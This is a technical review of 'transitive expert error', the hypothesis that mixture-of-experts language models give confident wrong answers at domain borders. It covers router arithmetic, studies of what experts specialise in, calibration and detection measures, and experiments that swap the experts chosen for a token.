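# Reducing confident cross-domain errors in mixture-of-experts models: routing changes, expert calibration and abstention

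## What is transitive expert error, and how does a mixture-of-experts model choose its experts?

Transitive expert error (TEE) is a hypothesised failure in which a specialist meets a problem that looks like one from their own field but works differently, and gives a confident, coherent answer whose causal reasoning is wrong. Mars (2026) introduced the term in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* to describe errors by human professionals, then extended it to AI systems that pass each input to one of several specialised components.

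The purest AI case is the sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, a neural network whose layers contain many parallel sub-networks called experts. For any given piece of text, a small learned component called the router selects the few experts that run. Most large language models that anyone can download now have this design. Li and Wicker (2026) report in *Variational Routing* that, at the time of writing, it was used by every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard, a public ranking based on users' votes.

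Mars illustrates the error with the question "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" Suppose a fisherman asks this about a trawl net that fills too fast. The words "net", "handle" and "load" are common in writing about computer networks, so the router selects experts that learned from such writing. These experts continue the familiar pattern, treating "load" as traffic and "net" as a computer network, and the model produces a competent paragraph on throughput. The question itself doesn't mention fishing, and a human reader might well make the same guess. The answer counts as an error only if the rest of the conversation makes clear that the question is about fishing and the model still answers about computers.

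### The hypothesis in people and in machines

The longest human example in the paper is the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts trained in physics and mathematics had priced derivatives with tools from their old fields. The tools seemed to fit because the standard formula for option prices uses the mathematics of heat flow, but traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour when someone models them. Mars argues that real skill caused the mistake, because someone without the physics would never have built those models. This makes TEE different from plain overconfidence and leads to the prediction that specialists in one field should do worse than complete novices on problems from a neighbouring field that only looks similar.

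Psychologists have found something close to this. In *Expertise as mental set*, which Mars does not cite, Wiley (1998) reviews one study in which expert bridge players adapted less well than novices to a new bidding procedure, and another in which expert accountants were less likely than novices to apply a tax rule they had just read that disqualified some standard deductions. But both studies changed the rules within the experts' own field, and neither tested specialists in a neighbouring one. Research on analogy points partly the other way. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) observe that people often miss a shared underlying structure because surface similarity largely drives what they recall, but that this failure appears less severe in experts than in novices. The human premise seems sound for some tasks, but the claim that experts at the borders of their field "reliably underperform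 novices" goes further than these studies do.

The hypothesis extends to machines through two causes. The first, which Mars calls structural similarity bias, is choosing a specialist by shared vocabulary and form while missing differences in how the two domains work. (The name is a little misleading, since the similarity is on the surface and the structure is what differs.) The second, authority persistence, is the tendency of confidence earned inside a domain to carry over outside it. In people, reputation and social pressure sustain it. For sub-networks, which have neither, the paper proposes a statistical mechanism: training rewards likely continuations of familiar-looking text, so the output stays fluent and the probabilities stay high whether or not the domain is right. Human raters who cannot spot the mismatch then fail to correct this in later training.

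The result, on this account, is a distinct type of hallucination, the general word for fluent but false output. It has four marks, which must occur together:

- high confidence: the model assigns high probability to its own words and does not hedge;
- structural plausibility: the answer has the right form and technical vocabulary, and its argument hangs together;
- causal incorrectness: the explanation applies another domain's model and so misstates how the thing works;
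- concentration at domain borders: the errors cluster where two domains meet instead of scattering evenly.

Good answers also have high confidence and structural plausibility, so these signs cannot distinguish TEE from success. Spotting the causal mistake requires knowledge of the right domain, and the clustering is visible only across a set of errors. To show that TEE occurs, a tester therefore needs many border cases with known correct answers. A border case is an input that shares vocabulary or form with one domain but belongs to another, or to none the model has learned. Testers can measure the harm by counting confident cross-domain errors, which are wrong answers given to border cases with high stated or computed confidence. The hypothesis excludes random mistakes from too little training, deliberate attacks on the router and corrupted weights.

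### One layer, step by step

Whether a router can make this mistake depends on what it computes. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Other parts of the network mix information from the surrounding text into this representation before the token reaches the feed-forward network. In a "dense" model, each layer has one feed-forward network that processes every token. A sparse MoE layer has $N$ such networks and runs only $k$ of them for each token. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version of this layer.

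Call the token's representation $x$. The router multiplies it by a learned table of weights $W_r$, with one row for each expert, and adds a learned offset $b_r$, which some models leave out:

$$s = W_r x + b_r$$

This gives every expert a routing score $s_i$. For rows of similar length, the score is highest where the representation points in the same direction as the expert's row, so in this limited sense the router does work by similarity. Top-k routing then keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to one, converts those scores into gate weights:

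$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}} \qquad \text{for } i \in S$$

Finally, the layer runs the selected experts on $x$ and adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$ in proportion to the gate weights:

$$h = \sum_{i \in S} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

The remaining experts do not run and leave no trace in $h$.

A toy layer with four experts, $k = 2$, no offset and a representation of just two numbers, $x = (1, 2)$, shows the arithmetic:

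| Expert | Row in the router | Routing score | Softmax over all four | Gate weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| C | (1, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.25 | does not run |
| D | (1, −1) | −1.0 | 0.02 | does not run |

If A outputs (4, 0) and B outputs (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.62 × (4, 0) + 0.38 × (0, 2), or about (2.5, 0.8). Expert C scored 0.1 below the cutoff, so it contributes nothing.

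If all four routing scores were 10 lower, A and B would still rank highest, and their gate weights would still be 0.62 and 0.38, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The layer's output would therefore not show that every expert scored badly.

Implementations vary in the order of the steps. Many compute the softmax over all the experts before selecting any. This picks the same experts because a softmax preserves the ranking, as *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out. The model in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) then rescales the selected experts' weights to add up to one, which gives the same gate weights as above. Li and Wicker describe a router that doesn't rescale them. Without rescaling, A and B in the toy layer would have weights of 0.45 and 0.28, a total of 0.73. If all four experts had scored the same, the total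 would have been 0.5. The total therefore slightly reflects how clearly the selected experts stood out, but, as with rescaling, the weights don't change if every score drops by the same amount.

Some models depart from the basic recipe in other ways. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes routers that add random noise to the scores before the selection, which keeps training from settling early on a few experts. *Harder Tasks Need More Experts* (2024) proposes a router that varies the number of experts with its confidence in the selection. Some models also include shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's selection. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for instance, has two shared experts and 64 ordinary ones in each MoE layer.

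This happens for every token at every MoE layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the open models that Yoon and colleagues examine, has 48 layers with 128 experts each and runs 8 experts per layer. Each token therefore requires 384 expert runs, and a 200-token answer requires 76,800. Newer models divide the work more finely. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, runs 16 of 896 experts per token, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

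Given these numbers, Mars's description of a query going to a computer science expert can only be shorthand for a pattern across tens of thousands of small selections. It also assumes that experts have domains. Each expert in an MoE layer outputs a list of numbers, not an answer. The model assigns a probability to its next word only after the last layer, when the outputs of all the layers have been combined, so "confident" describes a sub-network more loosely than it describes a physicist.

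### Two pathways to the error

Mars divides TEE in AI systems according to whether a better expert was available. In a routing-induced error, a suitable expert exists but the router selects another. The fishing question is an example if one of the model's experts has learned enough about fishing gear. In a coverage-induced error, no suitable expert exists, but some expert must still run.

The paper's example of a coverage-induced error is a question about how a market platform gains value as its users multiply. A model might have experts for computer networking and for graph theory, the mathematics of nodes and links, but none for the economics of platforms. The question shares many words with both fields, and either expert could produce an answer that sounds technical. People made a similar error with Metcalfe's law, the rule that a network's value grows with the square of its number of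 users. The rule came from telecommunications, but during the dot-com boom investors used it to value internet companies, whose connections were not all worth the same.

Some expert must always run because the top-k step returns $k$ experts, however low their scores are. This is a more basic cause than the one Mars gives, that gate weights have to sum to one. In the version without rescaling, the weights sum to less than one and $k$ experts still run.

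The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. Better selection can cure a routing-induced error, since the knowledge is already in the model. For a coverage-induced error it can do nothing, and the system has to decline or get help from elsewhere. The proposals line up roughly as follows:

| Pathway | Expected signs | Proposed interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Routing-induced | One expert active, high confidence, content from the wrong domain | Run several experts and check whether they disagree; in training, penalise one-sided routing when several experts fit about equally well; train representations to separate look-alike domains |
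| Coverage-induced | Low routing scores for all experts; experts disagree, or agree on an unsuitable model | Measure how far the input lies from every expert's training data; in training, penalise confident routing when all scores are low; decline to answer |
| Either | Signs of either kind | Train experts on border cases so that their confidence drops there; add a "meta-expert", a small module that judges whether the input lies within the system's competence |

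The table simplifies the proposals. Mars treats disagreement between experts as a sign of misrouting in one place and of missing coverage in two others, so an operator could not choose a remedy from disagreement alone. The sign "one expert active" also fits poorly with a model that always runs eight experts. It would have to mean that one expert takes most of the gate weight.

### Measures of confidence, detection and refusal

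Most of these interventions try to change a model's confidence or to act on it, and researchers judge such attempts with a handful of standard measures. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: in a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers that carry 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the departure from this ideal. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

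$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 answers fall into two confidence bins. The upper bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 45 of them (75%) are right. The lower bin holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 60%, and 22 of them (55%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, where a lower value means better calibration.

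An average of this kind can hide confident cross-domain errors. For example, a model might give 1,000 answers, all with 90% confidence. Of these, 980 are ordinary and well calibrated, with 882 right. The other 20 are border cases, and all of them are wrong. The ECE is still only 0.018, which most people would call excellent.

Temperature scaling, a common fix for poor calibration, divides the model's output scores by a number $T$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Engineers fit $T$ on a separate set of examples. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 without scaling, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 with $T = 2$. The ranking stays the same, so temperature scaling can make a wrong answer less confident but cannot correct it. Mars acknowledges that the fitted $T$ suits inputs like those used for fitting but is not guaranteed to suit unfamiliar ones.

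Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), shows how well a detector separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. For example, two unfamiliar inputs might score 0.8 and 0.4, and two familiar ones 0.5 and 0.1. The unfamiliar input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

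A model can be good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and still be poorly calibrated. Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*, compared MoE models for image recognition with their dense counterparts. The dense models consistently had lower ECE, but the MoE models were better at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones at all but one model size. The researchers suggest that the dense models got the size of their uncertainty right more often, while the MoE models were better at ranking inputs from less to more uncertain.

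Abstention means declining to answer, or handing the question to another system or a person. The answer rate is the share of inputs that a system answers. An error figure is hard to interpret without the answer rate, because any system can make fewer mistakes by answering fewer questions. If a model goes from 10 errors in 100 answers to 4 errors in 50, its error rate falls from 10% to 8%, but it now turns away half its users.

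### What the hypothesis rests on

TEE is so far an untested theory. Mars reports no new data, and the paper includes no experiment that recorded which experts were active when a model received the fishing question. Mars describes the failure cases for MoE models as theoretical illustrations that still need validation in deployed systems, and promises experiments. The paper went online on 7 January 2026, and Mars does not appear to have published those experiments by early December.

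The case therefore relies on other people's work, but its bibliography is weak. One entry is titled "The Coherence Trap" and has a subtitle about mixture-of-experts models, but its identifier leads to *The Coherence Trap* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), which studies manipulated images paired with matching deceptive text written by a language model. Another entry, on dynamic routing, seems to refer to *Harder Tasks Need More Experts* under a different title, though the description in the text fits the real paper well enough.

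The most important entry is a supposed 2023 paper, "Sparse MoEs meet Out-of-Distribution Detection", which looks like a garbled reference to the image-recognition study by Allingham and colleagues. Mars cites it to support two claims: that routers follow superficial word overlap, and that calibration-based filters miss the resulting errors. Experiments on images cannot test the claim about word overlap. The higher ECE supports the concern that MoE models are poorly calibrated, but the better detection of unfamiliar images suggests that the models may still contain a usable warning signal. Neither result covers border cases in text, where the input looks familiar by design.

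Mars also leaves open whether dense models make the same mistakes, through specialised circuits that form without a router. This may be the most important gap in the argument. If a dense model of similar ability answered the fisherman with a paragraph on throughput just as often, the router would not be the cause, and the case for fixing it would be much weaker.

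## Do the experts inside a language model have domains they can overstep?

TEE requires experts with bounded subjects, such as computer science. Researchers have closely studied what the experts in trained models process, but have done much less work on how they handle unfamiliar text. Experts in ordinary MoE models specialise, but rarely in what a person would call a subject.

Doubts about subject experts go back at least to Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI that runs two of its eight experts in each layer. In 2024, its developers found no "obvious patterns" linking a text's topic to the experts it activated (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, *RouterInterp*, 2026). This result may not be typical of other models. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that Mixtral's training caused it, because the experts probably began as copies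 of one dense network. Reports on later models, such as DeepSeek-V3, did show text from different fields activating different experts. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Experts readily divide up synthetic data with clear clusters, but specialisation on real text is still hard to measure, according to *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026).

### A few experts serve every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared routing across subjects in three open models: DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64 experts in each layer. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains, such as chemistry and the humanities. They recorded the softmax over all the routing scores at the last token of each question, then averaged these weights within each domain to rank the experts for that domain.

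For each pair of domains, they then listed each domain's top-ranked experts, as many as the model runs per token, and divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged about 0.87 in all three models. With lists of eight, sharing seven experts gives 0.78 and sharing all eight gives 1, so two domains typically shared seven or eight of their top-ranked experts.

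The researchers identified a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer that rank high in nearly every domain. In the representative layers they list, the committee receives between 30% and 71% of the routing weight. The router tends to send common words such as "the" and "which" to these experts and to spread technical terms over many others. When the researchers suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer, and it left more than a third of the questions unanswered. They acknowledge that they did not suppress equally busy experts outside the committee for comparison.

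The overlap may be somewhat inflated. The last token of a multiple-choice question leads into the answer in much the same way in every subject, so experts that handle this step would appear on every list. Membership also depends on how many experts run. When OLMoE ran four experts instead of eight, only 17% of the original committee remained. The results are evidence against maths and law having separate experts, but experts outside the committee could still hold subject knowledge.

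### Similar representations get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the router's table of weights, $W_r$. The scores it gives to two representations $x$ and $x'$ cannot differ by more than the distance between them allows:

$$\|W_r x - W_r x'\| \le \|W_r\| \, \|x - x'\|$$

Here $\|W_r\|$ is the largest factor by which the table can stretch any vector. The paper also proves a tighter version, which counts mainly the directions in which real representations vary. Similar representations therefore get similar scores, but the reverse does not hold. In the toy layer described earlier, the very different representations (1, 2) and (−3, 6) both activate experts A and B. A small change in scores can also change which experts make the cutoff. Moving from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2) barely changes the scores but replaces B with C.

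On this account, any specialisation among the experts comes from how the rest of the network arranges its representations. At the middle layers of five models, documents from different collections, one of maths and one of general web text, had less similar representations and shared fewer experts than documents from the same collection. This would explain why developers comparing whole fields see specialisation. Context also affects which experts a word activates. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" activated largely the same experts in the first layer whether the text was about daily life or programming, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

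At a finer scale, subject matter predicts little about which experts a text activates. The researchers compared the experts activated by solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition maths problems. Solutions by two different models to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly as many as one model's solutions to two different problems. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. Their routing diverged only when the model began to write its answer. A model not trained to reason at length showed no comparable overlap, so this may be specific to certain models.

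In the fishing net question, if the early layers already represent "net" as a computer network, the router is working as designed when it selects the matching experts. The mistake is in the representation, and a dense model could make the same one. Routing by similarity is therefore compatible with TEE, but it means the error probably originates before the router.

The experts are still not interchangeable. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* compares the experts that routers select with matched alternatives in six MoE architectures. The experts' territories overlap substantially, but the selected ones account for a token's representation better than the alternatives do.

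### What a single expert does

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tried to describe individual experts. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which its output, multiplied by its gate weight, had the largest effect on some token. A language model read these passages, along with the words the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. A second language model then used the description to distinguish ten new passages on which the expert was active from ten on which it was not.

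Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of active passages the scorer finds with the share of its picks that are right. The descriptions mostly name small tasks. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes the abbreviations of role-playing games. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the administrative geography of Iran. A few are closer to Mars's picture, such as an OLMoE expert that works mostly on legal and patent documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in narrow tasks, rather than in subjects or in simply processing particular words.

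They also checked whether the descriptions predict what experts do. For each of 30 experts in OLMoE, they had a language model write 20 prompts from the description alone, each paired with a word the expert should help produce. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. On prompts written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. The 80% figure is weak evidence on its own, since OLMoE leaves out 56 of its 64 experts for every token. The evidence is the contrast with the matched prompts, where the router consistently selected the expert.

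Lasy and colleagues think that this method makes experts look more consistent than they are. Passages with the largest effect show an expert's main behavior and can miss everything else it does. The test is also lenient, because with ten active and ten inactive passages, a scorer that always answers "active" gets an F1 of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues built a stricter test in which only 15% of passages were active and word overlap alone did not count. Always answering "active" scores 0.26 on this test, while descriptions made by Herbst and colleagues' method scored 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b.

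Their own method begins with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a representation into thousands of features, most of which correspond to something recognisable. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predict when the router selects it. They sorted descriptions of all these features into about 50 groups by meaning. The features of an expert with a single coherent domain should fall into one group, while features spread at random should fall into about 16.6. On average, an expert's features fell into 10.8 groups in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. For example, one expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

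The exact count depends on how fine the grouping is, because fifty groups can split a broad subject such as medicine into several. But no sensible grouping would put C and spices in the same subject. The researchers call this pattern superposed specialisation and offer two explanations. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Training also usually rewards routers for spreading tokens evenly over the experts, which in small batches with few topics forces tokens from the same topic onto different experts. Descriptions built from these features scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, well above the alternatives but far from fully explaining the routing.

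Other reports of subject experts come from researchers who have removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding ability, or have found experts that favour particular languages. Lasy and colleagues argue that such results show that an expert contributes to a language or task, but not that it does nothing else. Spanish might be only a small part of what an expert does, even if the expert often runs on Spanish text.

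A more direct test is to remove an expert and see what the model loses. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, did this in a very small model of about 80 million parameters. It has 1,024 tiny experts in each of its eight layers, and each expert responds to one direction in the representation and adds one direction to it. The router scores experts by the angle between the token's position and a learned centre for each expert, so that a researcher can read off what lies near it. Blocking a single expert gave these changes in the probability of the matching kind of word:

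| Kind of word | Change when the matching expert is blocked |
|---|---|
| Time ("before", "after") | −33.7% |
| Place names | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Connectives ("moreover") | −0.4% |

Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random one of 1,024 experts would seldom have run on those prompts anyway. The near-zero results for the number and connective experts have the same cause, since the router rarely selected them for the test prompts. Rewriting the place-name expert's output gave stronger support, cutting the probability of place names by 45.8% on relevant prompts and changing nothing on unrelated ones.

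So an expert can cause something that a label describes. However, Ternovtsii and Bilak judged only about 15% of their experts to be clear specialists, even in an architecture that favours specialists. The labels also name kinds of words, and an expert that raises the probability of "London" and "Paris" contains no theory of geography that could be misapplied.

### Why an expert is constrained only where it runs

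If experts lack subjects, they still have limits of another kind. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, asked when one can work out what the individual experts compute from the behaviour of the whole mixture. In their model, expert $j$ is a function $h_j(x)$ that predicts a number, and the observed answer $y$ follows a mixture of bell curves centred on the active experts' predictions:

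$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j \in S(x)} g_j(x)\, \phi\bigl(y - h_j(x)\bigr)$$

The set $S(x)$ and the gate weights $g_j(x)$ are as before, and $\phi$ is a bell curve of known width. The function $h_j$ appears in this formula only for inputs on which expert $j$ runs. Suppose that expert A handles all negative inputs and expert B all positive ones. However we changed A's predictions for positive inputs, the mixture would fit every observation equally well. No amount of such data can determine what A "should" do there, unless some assumption about its form carries over from the negative inputs.

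Nguyen and colleagues guarantee recovery of sparse experts only in the regions where they are active. Recovering an expert over the whole range of inputs requires further conditions, including enough exposure to the rest of that range. Even within a shared region, accurate overall predictions do not guarantee that each expert has been recovered accurately, because errors in two similar experts can partly cancel. The bound on the error with $K$ active experts grows in proportion to $\Delta^{-(2K-2)}$, where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two most similar experts. Halving that gap increases the bound fourfold with two active experts and 64-fold with four. With one active expert, the bound does not depend on the gap because there are no other contributions to separate.

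The same gap in the evidence appears during training. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model, the correction to an expert's output equals its routing probability multiplied by the remaining error, so the correction approaches zero as the probability does. With top-k routing, an expert gets no direct correction from tokens it does not process.

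Both results concern experts much simpler than those in a language model, and Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the number of experts is known. In a real network, an expert uses the same weights for every token, so training it on some tokens also changes what it would do with others. Training doesn't test that effect on tokens the expert doesn't receive. The claim that an expert has a domain is therefore soundest when "domain" means the set of representations the expert received in training, which may mix C with spices.

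The theory gives only partial support to TEE. It does not specify how an expert behaves on unfamiliar inputs, whereas Mars predicts that the expert will be fluent and confident. Any token routed to an expert is also inside that expert's region by definition, because the routing determines the region. The danger would come from tokens in parts of the region where few training tokens fell.

### Models whose experts do have subjects

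Some developers deliberately give each expert a subject by training it on separate data. Branch-Train-MiX, a method from 2024, trains copies of one language model on different domains and turns the copies' feed-forward networks into the experts of a single MoE model. It averages the remaining parts and then trains the whole model on the combined data.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed the need to combine the data, so that organisations could contribute an expert without sharing their documents. Each contributor starts from the same public model and trains a new expert alongside a frozen copy of the public one. The full version has eight experts: one for general web text and seven for fields such as maths, code and news. Scores on four kinds of task (out of 100) show how sharply the experts differ before they are combined:

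| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Maths expert alone | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
| Code expert alone | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
| News expert alone | 36.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| All eight combined | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

Here it makes sense to speak of overstepping, because the code expert does far worse outside its field than the generalist it started from. On MMLU it scores close to the 25% that guessing would give. Sending a question to the wrong expert also hurts performance. For comparison, Shi and colleagues had a language model read each question and pass it to a single expert. With four experts, the maths score was 41.5 when one model chose the expert and 21.5 when another did, against 50.4 for the maths expert alone.

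Still, these are drops in accuracy across whole benchmarks. TEE is a narrower claim about look-alike problems, and nobody has compared look-alike problems with plainly foreign ones in such models. The damage also depends on the training recipe. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) built BAR, a model that combines experts for maths, code, tool use and safety with a frozen "anchor" expert from the original model. When they fine-tuned the tool-use expert on tool-use data alone, its maths score fell to 12.3, from the original model's 23.6. When they mixed in general instructions, it was 21.8.

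An input that belongs to none of the training domains still has to go somewhere, and these designs handle it differently. FlexOlmo has an explicit default. Each domain expert $i$ has its own row $r_i$ in the router and a negative offset $b_i$, and it outranks the public expert only if

$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

A domain expert must therefore outscore the public, generalist expert by a margin to rank above it. In the four-expert version, before further router training, removing the offset lowered the average score from 46.7 to 45.8. The preference for the public expert has a limited effect, though, because the full model runs four of its eight experts for each token. At least three domain experts contribute even when the public one ranks first.

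BAR has no such margin. Its router must learn when to rely on the anchor by training on a small sample of instructions from every domain. Branch-Train-MiX also leaves this choice to a router, trained on the combined data. Both routers extrapolate on inputs unlike any of their training data, and all three designs always run some experts. The generalist serves as a fallback, but it still answers the question. The published benchmark averages do not separate out inputs that fall outside every expert's data.

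BAR performs best when it runs all five experts for every token, scoring 49.1 overall. It scores 48.2 with four experts, but only 36.8 with three and 31.1 with one, slightly below the original model's 31.3. On maths, it scores 12.2 with one expert, about half the original model's score. In the best version, the router can therefore go wrong only in how it weights the experts.

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) describes a way to train experts to specialise by subject without subject labels. During training, the router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Documents on similar subjects come to use similar pools. With only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, the model's accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 for an ordinary MoE model trained on the same data. With an eighth of the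 experts, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. Performance on a subject therefore depends on a smaller group of experts in EMO than in the ordinary model.

### What a domain label could attach to

Some of the proposed remedies require knowing which domain an expert covers. For instance, before an expert can be trained to be less confident on border cases, someone has to decide which cases lie on the border of its domain.

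The experts in the standing committee work on everything, so no single domain label is right for them, and reducing their influence for one subject would disturb the others. If Lasy and colleagues are right, most of the remaining experts would need several labels, and an intervention would have to establish which of them applies to the current token. The narrow jobs that Herbst and colleagues describe are easier to label, but those labels are of little use here, because a bracket-closing expert may be working properly in an answer that confuses two kinds of network. Where a label does look plausible, the suppression tests by Ternovtsii and Bilak suggest checking it by blocking the expert and confirming that the labelled ability suffers while others do not.

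The geometric account supports remedies that do not rely on subject names. An operator could measure how far a token's representation lies from those an expert received in training. The theory of expert recovery also supports using this distance to define an expert's boundary. The operator would have to measure it at each layer and keep measuring while the model writes, because the experts that run on a prompt do not reliably predict those that run on the answer.

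In EMO, a label could describe a pool of experts but not a single expert. Developers have a label for each expert from the start only in models such as FlexOlmo and BAR, because they chose each expert's training data. Even these labels, which describe the training data, don't show the limits of an expert's competence. For example, FlexOlmo's maths expert scored 15.8 on code, against 1.1 for the public model.

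## How often does the router choose badly, and do better choices reduce errors?

Researchers can test whether a trained model has a better set of experts for an input than the router chose by forcing it to run different ones and checking whether its predictions improve. These tests often find a better set, mostly where the model is unsure how to continue. Changing the selection while the model is running has usually raised factual scores by one or two points. A few gains are larger but harder to interpret.

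### Swapping the experts for one token

Yoon and colleagues froze four open models and tested how different routing choices would have changed their predictions. They had each model solve hard competition maths problems and kept one solution per problem with a correct final answer. For a given token and layer, they took the 32 experts with the highest routing scores, added random noise to the scores and selected the top $k$ again. Repeating this 32 times gave 32 alternative sets of experts, or routes, each needing the same amount of compute as the router's own. They then ran the rest of the model with each route and recorded the probability the model gave to the next token in the solution.

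They grouped tokens by the average of this probability over the 32 alternatives. A token is "confident" if the average is above 90%, "ambiguous" if it is between 50% and 90%, and "fragile" if it is 50% or less. For the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 problems gave these results:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Probability of the correct token, router's own route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
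| Probability of the correct token, best of the 33 routes | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 0.2 | 11.0 | 20.4 |
| Router's own route is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

On almost four-fifths of the tokens, the choice of route hardly matters because nearly every route leads to the right next token. On the rest, some alternative usually does much better than the router's own route, which is the best one less often than the 3% (1 in 33) expected by chance. A likely reason is that the noisy routes scatter around the router's own, so the best and worst results nearly always come from the noisy routes. The router's route still ranks in the top ten 36.7% of the time on fragile tokens, slightly more than the 30% expected by chance.

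Hindsight also accounts for a good deal of the 20.4-point gap. Yoon and colleagues identify the best route after seeing the correct token, and the best of 33 routes will beat a typical one even if they differ only by chance. If the routes' probabilities varied randomly around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would beat the router's own choice by about 21 points. The gap therefore shows that the choice of experts matters on these tokens and that the routing scores are a poor guide to the best route. It does not show that a better router could gain 20 points, because a router has to choose before the answer is known. The researchers acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement where the next token was itself determined partly by chance.

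The pattern holds in other layers and on other questions. On fragile tokens, the gap is 11.4 points in the first layer of the same model and 12.8 in a middle one. The gap may be largest in the last layer because no later layer can correct a mistake made there. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the last-layer gap is 21.2 points, though fewer of the tokens are fragile. The researchers changed only one layer at a time, so they could not tell whether poor choices in different layers add up or cancel out.

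The other three models also show large gaps on fragile tokens and gaps of at most 0.4 points on confident ones. The figures for fragile tokens in each model's last layer are:

| Model | Share of tokens | Router's own route | Best route | Gap | Own route is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 20.4 | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% | 11.8 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 11.9% | 42.6% | 67.5% | 24.9 | 0.6% |
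| OLMoE-1B-7B | 14.8% | 57.3% | 78.1% | 20.8 | 6.4% |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that routers are uninformative on fragile tokens, but OLMoE is at least a partial exception. Its own route averages 57.3% on these tokens, while the alternative routes average at most 50% by definition. On ambiguous tokens, where the alternatives average at most 90%, its own route reaches 95.3%. OLMoE's router clearly does better than a noisy version of itself, although better routes can still be found in hindsight.

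### Why the test misses confident errors

TEE predicts poor routing where the model is confident, but in these results it occurs where the model is unsure. Taken at face value, the 0.2-point gap on confident tokens is evidence against TEE, because choosing other experts for those tokens would have changed almost nothing.

However, the test could not have found TEE because every solution in the sample was correct. A fluent paragraph on computer networks in reply to a question about fishing, for example, would have been excluded. A "confident" token in this test is therefore one that the model gets right on nearly every route.

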